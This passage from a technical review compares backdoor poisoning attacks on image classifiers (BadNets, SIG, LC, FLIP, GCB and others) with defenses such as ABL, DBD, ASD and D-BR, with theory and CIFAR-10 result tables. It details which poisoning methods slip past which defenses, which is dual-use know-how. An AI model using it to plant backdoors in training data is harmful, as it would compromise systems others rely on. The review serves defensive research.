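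The number of images these attacks altered is unclear. Li and colleagues describe the rate as a share of the training data. For a clean-label attack on CIFAR-10, 10% of the training data would be the entire target class, and Turner and colleagues found that poisoning a whole class with LC made the network misclassify every ordinary image in it. But the victim of LC in the ABL experiments still had a CA of 83.4%, against 89.1% for a network trained on clean data, a smaller drop than losing a whole class would cause. On the traffic signs, with 43 classes, a tenth of the training data would be more than four times the size of an average class. The rate may instead be a share of the target class, but then the 1% setting would mean 50 striped images, and an ASR of 62% from so few would make SIG far more potent than Barni and colleagues found it. The results show that ABL can stop both attacks,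 but they give little evidence of how well it copes with a given amount of poison.

Li and colleagues identified SIG and Blend as harder to isolate because both spread the trigger over the background, where clean photographs can have similar patterns. They also noted that an attacker might evade the defense by keeping the loss of the poisoned samples high. They knew of no way to do this without controlling the victim's training, and left the question open.

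ABL depends on the trigger being easier to learn than the real classes. Its unlearning step also requires all the poisoned samples to share one target class. Li and colleagues considered both conditions inherent to backdoor attacks. An attacker who made the trigger hard to learn would need many more poisoned samples or end up with a weak backdoor.

### DBD: learning the pictures before the labels

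Huang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process*, examined features instead of losses. They trained one encoder with labels and another without, on the same poisoned data, and plotted the features in two dimensions. The poisoned samples formed their own tight cluster when the encoder was trained with labels, but lay among images of their true class when training was self-supervised. Without labels, training does not reward the network for treating a truck with a small square on it as anything other than a truck, and the cropping and recolouring used in self-supervised training also damage the trigger.

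DBD turns this into a defense with three stages.

In the first stage, the defender removes all labels and trains an encoder for 100 passes with SimCLR, so no label, true or false, affects the network. SimCLR was also the most vulnerable of the three self-supervised methods in the CTRL tests.

In the second stage the labels return. The defender freezes the encoder and trains only the classifier on top of it, for 10 passes, using every training example with the label it came with. If a triggered truck labeled "deer" has the features of a truck, the classifier can't easily fit that label without getting ordinary trucks wrong, so the example keeps a high loss. To make such examples stand out more, Huang and colleagues use symmetric cross-entropy,

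*H*(*p*, *q*) + *H*(*q*, *p*),

where *p* stands for the network's predicted probabilities, *q* for the attached label written as probabilities (1 for the labeled class, 0 for the rest), and *H* for the cross-entropy. The first term is the ordinary loss. The second swaps the roles of prediction and label. In an experiment with BadNets, this widened the gap between poisoned and clean examples considerably.

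The defender then sorts all the examples by this loss and removes the labels from the half with the highest loss.

The third stage trains the whole network, encoder included, by semi-supervised learning. The program trains the network on the labeled half of the images in the ordinary way. For each image in the unlabeled half, it guesses a label from the network's own predictions and trains the network on that guess. On CIFAR-10, this stage takes 190 passes, and the defender sorts the examples again after each one.

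In the second stage, all of the labels can influence the classifier but not the features. In the third, 25,000 of them can influence both. Gao, Bai and colleagues (2023) objected in *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* that training the classifier on the whole poisoned dataset in the second stage could already implant a backdoor. Huang and colleagues' experiments suggest that this risk is small, at least for the attacks they used. A plain classifier on the frozen encoder, with no filtering, had an ASR of 5.2% under BadNets and 12.2% under Blend. When they replaced the self-supervised encoder with one trained on the labels and kept the rest of DBD, both attacks succeeded almost every time, so most of the protection evidently comes from the first stage.

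The third stage brings labels back into the encoder's training because the classifier on the frozen encoder had a CA of only about 82%. Under BadNets, this stage raised the CA to 92.4% and reduced the ASR to 1.0%. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that if the defender keeps too large a share of the labels, poisoned samples can get in among them and create the backdoor again. Any poisoned sample with a convincing label gets in this way.

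DBD thus assumes that triggered images stay near their true class when the model learns without labels, and that the label on a poisoned image will therefore look wrong.

### What the DBD paper reported on clean-label attacks

Huang and colleagues tested DBD against only one clean-label attack, LC, and not against SIG. They let LC change each pixel value by at most 16 or 32 out of 255, and they poisoned 2.5% or 0.6% of the training set (25% or 6% of the target class). Across these four settings, the ASR ranged from 92.2% to 99.3% without a defense and was below 0.5% with DBD.

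This success doesn't fit neatly with the theory behind the method. An LC image's label is correct, because its true class is the target class. If the image stayed near its true class in the encoder's features, its label would look right and DBD would keep it. Huang and colleagues suggest in an appendix that, to a network, LC's pixel changes resemble features of other classes. An LC bird may therefore move towards planes or frogs in the encoder's features, which makes the label "bird" look wrong even though a person still sees a bird.

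*Backdoor Defense through Self-Supervised and Generative Learning* (Sabolić, Grubišić and Šegvić, 2024) also found LC images far from the target class, although in its map they lay apart from all ordinary images rather than among other classes. In both cases, the explanation depends on adversarial pixel changes, which SIG does not make, so DBD's success against LC gives no reason to expect the same against SIG.

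DBD may also not have identified the LC images as well as its filtering results suggest. Only 13 of the 1,250 poisoned images were in the half of the dataset (25,000 examples) that kept its labels. But when Huang and colleagues ranked the images within the target class by loss, the ranking separated poisoned images from clean ones only weakly. About 33% of the 2,250 highest-loss images were poisoned, compared with 25% expected from a random draw. More than 500 poisoned images were therefore in the lower-loss part of the class, yet nearly all of these were still outside the half of the dataset that kept its labels.

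The likely reason is the target class, "cat" (class 3 in CIFAR-10), which is easy to confuse with "dog". Most cat images, poisoned or not, probably had losses too high for DBD to keep their labels. More poisoned images might have kept their labels if the target class had been easier to recognise. In the later comparison by Xu and colleagues, LC did evade DBD when the target was "airplane" and the attacker poisoned twice as large a share of the class, though the higher poison rate may account for some of that success.

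### ASD: two pools and two ways of reading the loss

Gao and colleagues proposed adaptive splitting (ASD) as an improvement on both ABL and DBD. In their view, ABL isolates its examples too early and never revises the choice, and DBD spends too long training its encoder. ASD divides the data into a clean pool, whose labels the defender uses, and a polluted pool, whose images stay in training without their labels. It updates the pools after every pass and trains the network on both, using the same semi-supervised method as DBD's last stage.

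Unlike ABL and DBD, ASD needs some trusted data to start with, though only ten images per class. These form the initial clean pool, while the entire training set forms the polluted pool. Over the first 60 passes, the defender enlarges the clean pool by ten images per class every five passes, choosing those with the lowest loss. Choosing within each class keeps the small pool balanced, but it also means that some images have to come from the target class, whether or not they are poisoned. From pass 60 to pass 90, the defender therefore ignores class and admits the 50% of all examples with the lowest loss.

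In ASD, a low loss is a reason to trust an example, whereas in ABL it is a reason for suspicion. The two are compatible because the networks train on different labels. ABL's network trains on every label and quickly fits the poisoned ones. ASD's network trains only on labels that already seem correct, so it still classifies a triggered truck labeled "deer" as a truck, and the false label has a high loss.

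Some clean images also have a high loss at this stage because they are hard. Leaving them out lowers accuracy, and the defender can't distinguish them from poisoned samples by the size of the loss. For the last 30 passes, Gao and colleagues therefore added a test of how quickly each example's loss falls. The defender copies the network, trains the last three layers of the copy for one pass on the full dataset with all its labels, and measures the drop in each example's loss. Under BadNets, the losses of the poisoned samples dropped to zero in that pass, while those of the hard clean images fell much less. The defender moves the examples with the smallest drop into the clean pool and discards the copy.

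This last test applies ABL's idea to a disposable copy of the network, so the backdoor never reaches the real one. ASD trusts two kinds of examples, those that a cautiously trained network already classifies as labeled and those that ordinary training fits slowly. It assumes poisoned samples are neither, which means their labels must look wrong at first and then be learned quickly.

Xu and colleagues group ASD with the self-supervised defenses. The grouping is slightly loose because ASD has no separate stage in which an encoder trains without any labels. But like those defenses, ASD protects the network by keeping doubtful labels from influencing its features.

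### D-BR: features that change when the picture is turned

Chen, Wu and Wang (2022), in *Effective Backdoor Defense by Exploiting Sensitivity of Poisoned Samples*, used a network that already has the backdoor to distinguish poisoned images from clean ones. They observed that the features of a triggered image change more than those of a clean image when the defender transforms the picture, for example by rotating it slightly. In such a network the trigger tends to dominate the features, whatever object is in the picture, because triggers vary far less than objects do and the network overfits to them. A rotation can disrupt the trigger, and the features then change substantially because they depend mainly on the object. A clean photograph of a truck has no trigger to disrupt, and the truck is still recognisable after the rotation, so the features change less.

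Chen and colleagues use a measure called feature consistency towards transformations, which compares each training image's features before and after a transformation. They treat images with stable features as clean and those with unstable features as poisoned. One of the two defenses built on this measure trains a new network from scratch. The other, D-BR, repairs the existing network by alternately unlearning the images marked as poisoned and relearning those marked as clean.

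D-BR therefore relies on features that the poisoned labels have helped to form. In this respect it is closer to ABL than to DBD, even though Xu and colleagues list it beside DBD. It treats examples as clean if their features change little under a simple transformation. This assumes that each poisoned image contains a trigger strong enough to control the features but fragile enough for the transformation to disturb. Small patches fit that description well. A pattern covering the whole image may not, since much of it could survive a small rotation.

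### Other methods in the comparisons

Later comparisons include four more defenses, which, like D-BR, start from a victim model that the defender has already trained on the poisoned data.

EP removes suspicious neurons from the network instead of sorting the training examples. It examines each neuron's pre-activation, the weighted sum of inputs from which the neuron computes its output. According to Xu and colleagues, these values fall into two separate groups in a neuron that carries the backdoor, but not in an ordinary neuron.

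MSPC multiplies an image's pixel values and checks whether the victim model's prediction stays the same. A stable prediction suggests poison, because a strong trigger tends to preserve the prediction when ordinary content no longer would. This is almost the reverse of D-BR, which treats instability as the sign of poison, but D-BR alters images differently and measures features rather than predictions.

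PIPD isolates suspected samples over several rounds, whereas ABL isolates them in one step. ReBack is designed for speed and takes under four minutes to split the data and remove the backdoor once the victim model is trained.

### What the defenses cost to run

Xu and colleagues timed all eight methods on CIFAR-10. Standard training of the victim model took 997 seconds, and the totals for the last five methods below include that time.

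| Defense | Starts from | Sorting the data (seconds) | Total (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABL | Poisoned data | 437 | 2,166 |
| DBD | Poisoned data | 17,672 | 26,971 |
| ASD | Poisoned data and a few clean images | 4,702 | 7,293 |
| D-BR | Poisoned data and victim model | 656 | 5,553 |
| EP | Poisoned data and victim model | None | 1,050 |
| ReBack | Poisoned data and victim model | 112 | 1,201 |
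| PIPD | Poisoned data and victim model | 1,325 | 2,760 |
| MSPC | Poisoned data and victim model | 1,844 | 3,193 |

ABL takes about twice as long as ordinary training. DBD takes 27 times as long, or seven and a half hours, on a dataset of very small images. The stages before the final fine-tuning take up about two thirds of that time. Most of this is encoder training, because the second stage trains only a small classifier.

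Huang and colleagues had expected the defense to need much less computation. They estimated that the first stage needs roughly four times as much as ordinary training, the second 0.6 times and the third twice, for a total of less than seven times. The difference may be due to how long the encoder trains. They used 1,000 passes when they mapped the features, but only 100 for the defense itself, because they found that 100 were enough to keep the backdoor out.

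## What follows from the design of the attacks alone

The protection DBD gets from training its encoder without labels depends partly on whether the attacker changed the labels or the images. That part can be worked out by logic, without training a network. The arguments are short and valid, but each covers less than it first seems to.

### Attacks that leave the images alone

A training set consists of a list of images *X* and a list of labels *Y*. A clean-image attack such as FLIP or GCB replaces *Y* with a partly false list *Y*′ and leaves *X* unchanged. Any test *g* that uses only the images therefore gives the same result, *g*(*X*), on the clean and poisoned sets. It flags poisoned data exactly as often as clean data.

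Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, give a more general form of this argument. A coin toss decides whether a dataset of *N* examples is clean or poisoned, and a detector has to guess which. Even if the detector knows both distributions exactly, its error rate is at least

½ − ½ TV(*P*₀ᴺ, *P*₁ᴺ),

where *P*₀ᴺ and *P*₁ᴺ are the distributions of clean and poisoned datasets. TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. A clean-image attack doesn't change the distribution of images, so for a test that uses only images the distance is 0 and the error rate is ½.

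The labels can make up for this. If every image had exactly one true class and the clean data contained no labeling mistakes, a truck labeled "deer" would never appear in it. A detector that knew the clean distribution could then recognise the attack from a single false label. Real datasets contain mistakes and no defender knows the clean distribution, but a test that uses both the image and its label still has this information available.

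The argument also applies to whole datasets. Suppose the attacker relabels the bluest photographs and a defender ranks photographs by blueness. The poisoned samples would rank highest, and the detector would have an AUROC close to 1. (AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random poisoned sample above a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5.) But the same photographs would rank highest if nobody had changed the labels, so the defender could not tell from the ranking whether there had been an attack.

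The argument favors DBD. An encoder trained only on *X* is the same as one trained the same way on the clean set, given the same random choices in training. A clean-image attacker therefore has no influence on the encoder until DBD's second stage, which reintroduces the labels.

### Attacks that leave the labels alone

A clean-label attack changes an image *x* into *x*′ and keeps its label *y*. Let *c*(*x*) be the class a careful person would see in the image. The attacker keeps the change faint, so *c*(*x*′) = *c*(*x*). A test *h* that only compares this class with the label gives the same result as before the attack, since *h*(*c*(*x*′), *y*) = *h*(*c*(*x*), *y*).

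This argument is weaker than the one about clean-image attacks, where the images were identical. *c*(*x*′) = *c*(*x*) holds for people, but it is only an assumption for a network used in their place. LC can break this assumption, since its pixel changes may make the features a network extracts fit a correct label poorly. CTRL breaks it in the attacker's favour, because its trigger moves features towards the class that the poisoned images already belong to, so they may fit their labels even better than before.

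A test can also use information other than an image's content. SIG adds the same wave to a large share of the images in one class, so a defender who compared the average pixel frequencies of the ten classes might well notice it.

Discarding the labels doesn't remove a clean-label trigger either. The attacker changed only the images, so an encoder trained on them without labels still depends on the poisoned *X*′, and the labels the defender discarded were true. Xu and colleagues give this as the reason self-supervised defenses struggle with such attacks.

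The argument shows only that the trigger is still there to learn. An encoder might not learn it, as mostly happened with the small corner patch in the CTRL experiments. But the attack can work even if the encoder doesn't connect the trigger with a class. If the encoder's features capture the stripes, a classifier trained on those features later can make the connection, because every striped image has the target label.

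### What a trained network adds

None of this explains why ABL fails against FLIP. ABL scores an example by its loss, −log *p*(*y*′ | *x*; θ), where θ is the network's weights. The false labels affect this loss directly through *y*′ and indirectly through θ, which is trained on all the pairs. EP and D-BR use activations or features instead of losses, but these also depend on θ.

According to Xu and colleagues, such defenses are weak because clean-image attacks leave the images unchanged, which makes anomalies hard to find in the data distribution or the model's activations. This explains the difficulty with the image distribution but not with the activations. Training on false labels changes the network, so its activations or losses could in principle reveal the poisoned samples. Whether they do depends on how networks learn, which can't be determined from the design of the attack alone.

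### Why a clean-label trigger should lower the loss

For clean-label attacks, Xu and colleagues at least offered an argument about which way the loss moves, in an appendix to their paper on CLIP-guided defense. The July 2025 version had a faulty step. They reasoned that the trigger raises the probability of the target class to *p*ₜ, which leaves at most 1 − *p*ₜ for the attached label, and that this lowers the loss. But a lower probability for the attached label means a higher loss.

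In a clean-label attack every poisoned sample has the target label, *y* = *t*, so it is a mistake to treat the label and the target as different classes. The probability of the attached label is therefore *p*ₜ, and when the trigger raises *p*ₜ, the loss −log *p*ₜ falls. A later revision of the appendix contains this explanation.

For example, suppose a partly trained network gives an image's label a probability of 0.6, for a loss of 0.51, and the trigger adds 2 to the raw score of the target class. If the label is the target class, its probability rises to 0.92 and the loss falls to 0.09. If the label is another class, and the target class started with a probability of 0.1, the label's probability falls to 0.37 and the loss rises to 1.0.

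The corrected argument still gives only the direction of the trigger's effect on the loss, not its size. A loss-based defense has to tell poisoned images from clean ones, and late in training the clean images also have losses near zero, so the trigger can't lower a poisoned image's loss much below theirs. In LC, the attacker also makes the image harder to classify before adding the pattern, which tends to raise its loss.

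The revised appendix also contains a theorem, which assumes that a clean-label poisoned sample falls below the chosen loss threshold with probability at least 1 − α. Among *n* such samples, the probability that the share caught is less than 1 − α − η is then at most exp(−2*n*η²), or about 1% for 2,500 poisoned images and η = 0.03. The theorem limits how much chance can plausibly reduce the share caught, but it does not show that the losses are low. It also requires a scoring model that is independent of the examples it scores, whereas Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they trained their model on the same images it scored.

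### GCB's lower bound on attack success

The corresponding theory for clean-image attacks concerns their success rather than their detection. In the GCB paper, Xu and colleagues consider two distributions of images from outside the target class. *P*₁ is the distribution of the photographs that the attacker selects for relabeling, and *P*_T is that of the triggered test images. Let

δ = the probability that the victim model does not assign an image from *P*₁ to the target class,

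ε = TV(*P*_T, *P*₁).

Then ASR ≥ 1 − δ − ε.

To prove this, let *A* be the set of images that the victim assigns to the target class, so that *P*₁(*A*) = 1 − δ and *P*_T(*A*) = ASR. The two distributions' probabilities for *A* differ by at most ε, by the definition of total variation distance. Therefore, ASR ≥ *P*₁(*A*) − ε = 1 − δ − ε.

If the victim assigns 98% of images like the relabeled ones to the target class, and ε is 0.05, the attack success rate (ASR) is at least 93%. If ε is 0.6, the guaranteed minimum drops to 38%, and at 0.98 or more there is no guarantee.

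GCB may well be close to the empty case, because its trigger is weaker in the relabeled photographs than in the redrawn test images. Xu and colleagues credit this asymmetry for GCB's resistance to defenses, but it also makes ε larger. If a classifier could tell the two groups apart with 95% accuracy, given equal numbers of each, ε would be at least 2 × 0.95 − 1 = 0.9. The bound would then guarantee an ASR of only 8%, while the measured rate on CIFAR-10 is 100%. That is no contradiction, since the bound is only a minimum, but it would leave most of the attack's success unexplained. The exact relation is

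ASR = 1 − δ + [*P*_T(*A*) − *P*₁(*A*)],

and the bracket can be positive. A stronger trigger at test time can push the ASR above the rate at which the victim assigns images like the relabeled ones to the target class.

The bound does not guarantee any level of clean accuracy (CA). A network that classifies every image as "airplane" has δ = 0 and, if airplane is the target class, an ASR of 100%. However, a low δ does require the victim to misclassify some clean images. At a poison rate of 1%, *P*₁ covers the 1% of non-target images that show the chosen property most strongly. Test images come from the same population, so about 90 of CIFAR-10's 9,000 non-target test images should resemble the relabeled ones. With δ at 0.02, the victim would misclassify about 88 of them without any trigger. A cleanly trained network would classify roughly 84 of the 90 correctly, so CA would fall by about 0.8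 points unless the victim did better elsewhere.

If the true drop at this poison rate is under half a point, as Xu and colleagues say, δ is probably closer to 0.4 than to 0.02. But they note that the drop depends on the rule the victim learns and doesn't have to equal the poison rate.

The bound also has no bearing on detection. The proof doesn't use the fact that the training images are unaltered, so the bound applies equally to BadNets, which ABL stops easily. In BadNets, ε is 0 if the attacker adds the same square to the same kinds of images in training and at test time.

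### Triggers that are natural features

GCB's trigger, usually a colour cast, was already in the photographs before the attack. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a natural feature without assumptions about the data. They pasted computer-generated hats onto ImageNet photographs of cats and left the labels correct. A network trained on these images became more likely to answer "cat" whenever a picture contained a hat. It could have learned the same rule from an unaltered dataset in which many cats wore hats. In another of their examples, where nobody tampered with the training data, adding a tennis ball to a picture makes an ordinary ImageNet classifier answer "tennis ball".

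Such shortcuts seem to be common. For example, *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports a small patch that works as a trigger in a VGG16 network trained on clean data. A defender who searches a network for a pattern that forces one answer may therefore find a pattern that nobody planted. Pichler and colleagues observe that almost no defenses have been tested for false alarms on clean models, because their evaluations include only backdoored ones.

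Pichler and colleagues prove a theorem related to the argument Khaddaj and colleagues make from examples. It applies to any detector that is given the clean distribution but no information about the attacker. If there are infinitely many possible training examples, then for every such detector there is some clean distribution and some attack against which it does no better than guessing. If the number of possible examples is finite, the training set needed for a fixed error rate grows roughly with the square root of that number. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values with 256 levels each, so the required number of training examples would be about 3,700 digits long. This is a worst case over every conceivable distribution, most of which look nothing like photographs, and Pichler and colleagues accept that detection can work in specific settings.

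GCB fits the argument of Khaddaj and colleagues better than their own hat example does, because pasting a hat alters the image, while GCB leaves it unchanged. Inspecting the colour cast cannot show that it is a trigger. GCB's labels are easier to fault, because it labels trucks as airplanes. Calling those labels wrong still requires an assumption, since "airplane" could in principle be a category that covers aircraft and anything with a certain tint. But the assumption is modest, and a small set of trusted examples is enough to support it. The detector *SCR* (2026) requires such a set.

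*RPP* (2026) guarantees detection of a poisoned sample if the trigger exceeds a positive minimum size and random noise lowers the triggered image's target-class probability. This guarantee cannot cover GCB's training images, because the attacker does not change them.

Khaddaj and colleagues propose assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They define the strength of a feature as

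*s*(*k*) = *g*(*k* + 1) − *g*(*k*),

where *g*(*k*) is the network's average margin for the correct label on images with the feature, after training on *k* other examples that have it. If an attack works, *g* must rise a great deal between zero poisoned samples and the full number, so *s* must be large somewhere along the way.

To check this, they trained 100,000 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10 for each of eight dirty-label and clean-label setups. When they used the true list of poisoned samples to estimate the trigger's strength, the estimates separated poisoned samples from clean ones with an AUROC of at least 0.97 in seven setups. In the eighth, where 5% of the training set was poisoned, the AUROC was only 0.61. Half of the poisoned samples were enough for the networks to learn the backdoor, so one more made no difference and the measured strength was about zero. Training on random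 30% subsets raised the AUROC to 0.99. Their detector, which has to work without the list, scored between 0.74 and 0.96.

They did not test a clean-image attack, and GCB looks like a difficult case. It works with as few as 45 false labels, so an attacker who uses 450 could cause the same saturation. Photographs just below the attacker's cutoff also have nearly the same tint but true labels, which makes it harder to separate examples with the feature from examples without it.

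In *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025) prove a more optimistic theorem. If a data source was once clean and someone later poisons it effectively, a fast test can detect this with better odds than guessing, whatever the attacker's computing power. This is compatible with the theorem by Pichler and colleagues, in which the attacker only has to change the data, whether or not the backdoor works. The improvement over guessing may be small, though, and the defender needs data from the clean period for comparison, which a company whose annotator was dishonest from the first day doesn't have.

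## Head-to-head comparisons of defenses

An attack's design suggests which defenses will work poorly against it, but not how poorly. Whether DBD removes GCB's backdoor, or ABL removes SIG's, depends on how networks train in practice. The most direct test is to poison one dataset with many attacks, run several defenses on each poisoned version, and measure how often the trigger still works.

### Eleven attacks on CIFAR-10

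Xu and colleagues' paper on CLIP-guided defense has the fullest comparison. They trained a PreActResNet18, an 18-layer network common in backdoor research, on CIFAR-10 poisoned by each of eleven attacks in turn. The target class was always "airplane", and each attack altered about 2,500 training examples, or 5% of the training set. They then ran eight existing defenses against every attack, using, where possible, the implementations in *BackdoorBench* (2024), a shared code library and benchmark with 20 attacks and 32 defenses.

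Six of the eleven are dirty-label attacks. BadNets and Blend use a fixed trigger, and the other four use a dynamic one. WaNet warps each picture slightly, BPP reduces the number of distinct colours, IAB is Nguyen and Tran's input-aware attack, and SSBA uses sample-specific triggers. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in percent, first with no defense and then with ABL, DBD, ASD and D-BR.

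| Attack | Kind | No defense | ABL | DBD | ASD | D-BR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Dirty-label, fixed | 93.8 | 1.1 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Blend | Dirty-label, fixed | 99.8 | 4.4 | 100.0 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| WaNet | Dirty-label, dynamic | 96.9 | 81.2 | 2.6 | 8.8 | 60.2 |
| BPP | Dirty-label, dynamic | 99.2 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 99.4 | 85.5 |
| IAB | Dirty-label, dynamic | 94.9 | 83.0 | 0.0 | 19.8 | 84.8 |
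| SSBA | Dirty-label, dynamic | 97.3 | 3.9 | 2.4 | 7.1 | 3.0 |
| CTRL | Clean-label | 95.9 | 2.4 | 57.8 | 89.3 | 98.3 |
| SIG | Clean-label | 93.9 | 0.4 | 97.5 | 99.5 | 49.6 |
| LC | Clean-label | 98.4 | 5.2 | 98.3 | 9.8 | 1.7 |
| FLIP | Clean-image | 99.2 | 99.6 | 1.6 | 62.2 | 22.1 |
| GCB | Clean-image | 100.0 | 100.0 | 6.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Average | | 97.2 | 43.7 | 42.7 | 45.7 | 46.1 |

The four defenses perform about equally well on average, but ABL and DBD fail on opposite attacks, so choosing between them means choosing which kind of attack to stop. ABL cuts the success rate of every clean-label attack to 5.2% or less but does nothing against FLIP or GCB. DBD cuts FLIP and GCB to below 7% but leaves SIG and LC at full strength and CTRL at more than half.

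Of the three clean-label attacks, DBD noticeably weakens only CTRL. This is a little surprising, because CTRL was built for encoders trained without labels and worked best on SimCLR, which DBD uses, so one would expect it to survive DBD better than SIG does.

Clean accuracy (CA) also fits the crossed pattern. DBD raised it from 89.9% to 92.3% under FLIP and from 88.6% to 91.2% under GCB, as expected if it discards most of the false labels. ABL lowered CA to 84.8% under FLIP and 85.5% under GCB, and did not remove the backdoor. Over all eleven attacks, CA averaged 87.5% with ABL, compared with 91.7% for both DBD and no defense.

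### Defenses that use both kinds of evidence

ASD borrows from both ABL and DBD, but clean-label and clean-image attacks both get past it. CTRL, SIG, FLIP and GCB all keep an ASR of at least 62%, probably because an example can enter ASD's clean pool in two ways. A clean-label image can get in because its label matches the prediction of a cautiously trained network. A clean-image sample can get in later if the network learns its false label slowly.

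Under GCB, ASD raised clean accuracy from 88.6% to 90.9% but left the attack success rate at 100%, so a defender who checked only accuracy would think the defense had worked.

D-BR, which looks for features that change when the picture is rotated or otherwise transformed, gives less consistent results. Three of them fit the method's assumption. LC's trigger is a small pattern that a rotation can easily disturb, and D-BR cuts its ASR to 1.7%. CTRL's ASR stays at 98.3%, and much of its pattern should survive because it repeats across the whole picture. GCB's ASR stays at 100%, and its training images contain no added pattern to disturb. Two other results don't fit. Blend also covers the whole picture, yet D-BR removes it completely, though clean accuracy falls from 93.7% to 85.1%. FLIP adds nothing to the training images either, yet D-BR reduces its ASR to 22.1%.

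### Failures on dirty-label attacks

ABL and DBD each fail to stop some of the six dirty-label attacks, so something other than an unaltered image or a correct label can also defeat these defenses.

ABL fails on WaNet, BPP and IAB. In the original versions of these attacks, the attacker controls the training as well as the data. Xu and colleagues note that such attacks can often be turned into pure data poisoning by adding "noise" images, which keep the network from settling on one simple pattern. SSBA has no noise images, and ABL stops it easily. The trigger varies from picture to picture in all four attacks, so variation alone doesn't explain the difference. The difference seems to depend on whether the network can learn the trigger quickly, and false labels on untouched images are only one way to slow that learning.

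DBD fails on Blend and BPP, probably because the encoder learns these triggers even without labels. Blend keeps an ASR of 100% under DBD even though it uses false labels, which are the evidence DBD was designed to use. If the encoder also learns SIG's stripes, that would help explain why SIG evades DBD.

BPP also defeats all four defenses in the table. Choosing between ABL and DBD based on the expected attacker would therefore not stop every attack, even among those that change both the image and the label.

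### The other four defenses

EP, which prunes suspicious neurons, has nearly the same pattern of results as ABL. It leaves CTRL, SIG and LC at 12.5% or less, but FLIP at 98.5% and GCB at 99.9%. EP doesn't use the training loss, so if these figures are right, the weakness against clean-image attacks is not limited to methods that track losses. EP also fails on Blend and WaNet.

MSPC, which checks whether predictions stay the same when pixel values are multiplied, shows the opposite pattern. It reduces the attack success rate to 17.2% for FLIP and 23.9% for GCB, but leaves it at 77.3% for CTRL and 89.4% for LC. It does stop SIG, at 10.3%, while DBD and ASD do not.

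ReBack takes neither side consistently. It nearly eliminates LC, at 1.0%, but leaves CTRL at 96.2% and GCB at 71.6%.

PIPD has the best average of the eight, at 20.3%. It holds every attack that alters images to 17.2% or less, including the three dynamic attacks that ABL misses. It fails only on FLIP (66.9%) and GCB (87.7%). Its repeated rounds of isolation evidently help with triggers that are hard to isolate in one step, but help much less when the training images contain no added trigger.

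### Trusted examples and methods for noisy labels

All of these defenses work on poisoned data with few or no trusted examples. Other methods start from a larger trusted set, typically 5% of the training data, and use it to repair the victim model. Xu and colleagues tested four and averaged the results over each kind of attack:

| Defense with 5% clean data | ASR on clean-label attacks (%) | ASR on clean-image attacks (%) |
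|---|---|---|
| Fine-Pruning | 58.0 | 17.7 |
| MCR | 82.5 | 38.5 |
| I-BAU | 16.0 | 6.6 |
| ANP | 24.9 | 0.3 |

All four defenses do better against clean-image attacks than against clean-label ones. A plausible reason is that clean-image attacks depend on false labels, and the trusted examples supply true ones. Trusted examples of ordinary airplanes are less useful for teaching a model that a faint wave is not a feature of airplanes.

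The averages hide some differences within each kind. In the GCB paper, Xu and colleagues tested seven more methods with 2,500 trusted examples. FT-SAM cut FLIP to 0.5% and GCB to 1.8%, but left SIG at 49.5%. SAU cut FLIP to 0.5%, GCB to 5.4% and SIG to 0.8%, but left Blend at 32.2%. The other five methods left GCB at 21.1% or higher. So the crossed pattern does not hold for every defense, and a defender with enough trusted data can stop prominent attacks of both kinds with a single method.

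Five training methods designed to tolerate mislabeled examples did not reliably stop clean-image attacks when Xu and colleagues tested them on CIFAR-10, even though these attacks change only labels. GCB kept an ASR of 100% with all five. A variant of FLIP with an optimised trigger started at 78.2% and fell to 9.4% with the best method, but was at 82.8% with another. Xu and colleagues suggest that GCB still works because its false labels are systematic rather than random. Random errors give the network no consistent pattern to learn, whereas GCB's false labels all train it to associate the same colour cast with "airplane".

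### Two sets of results for ABL

The CLIP-guided defense performed best in the main comparison, with an average ASR of 0.2%, but the group that ran the comparison also invented both that defense and GCB. This conflict of interest is a good reason to look for a second source, though it doesn't make the measurements wrong.

The same group's GCB paper contains another table of defenses on CIFAR-10. It covers nine of the eleven attacks and includes ABL but not DBD. The ABL results are very different:

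| Attack | ASR in the CLIP-guided paper (%) | CA there (%) | ASR in the GCB paper (%) | CA there (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1.1 | 90.8 | 72.5 | 41.0 |
| Blend | 4.4 | 86.2 | 0.0 | 58.6 |
| WaNet | 81.2 | 89.9 | 26.2 | 77.3 |
| BPP | 99.8 | 89.1 | 18.3 | 49.3 |
| IAB | 83.0 | 89.3 | 31.5 | 62.5 |
| SSBA | 3.9 | 88.6 | 82.6 | 59.8 |
| SIG | 0.4 | 88.2 | 50.1 | 54.3 |
| FLIP | 99.6 | 84.8 | 99.0 | 50.0 |
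| GCB | 100.0 | 85.5 | 100.0 | 69.3 |

The two papers' results conflict on whether ABL, a loss-based defense, stops the clean-label attack SIG. In one paper, ABL almost eliminates the backdoor and lowers accuracy by about five points. In the other, it removes only half of the backdoor's effect and severely reduces the classifier's accuracy. The only results that match are ABL's failures on FLIP and GCB.

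The poison rate may account for part of the gap. The default in the GCB paper is 1%, compared with 5% in the comparison of eleven attacks, and many attacks are weaker at the lower rate. In another experiment in the GCB paper, undefended BadNets had an ASR of 73.8%. If the ABL test used the same setting, ABL lowered the ASR by only 1.3 percentage points, to 72.5%, while halving the accuracy.

A clean accuracy of 41% looks more like a malfunction of the defense than a sign that the attack resisted it. ABL always isolates a fixed share of the examples and unlearns them, whether or not they are poisoned. If most of them are clean, the network unlearns them and keeps the backdoor. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, measured the damage from that mistake by running defenses on CIFAR-10 with no poison in it. ABL reduced clean accuracy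 from 91.2% to 70.4%, DBD to 70.1%, and ASD to 86.0%.

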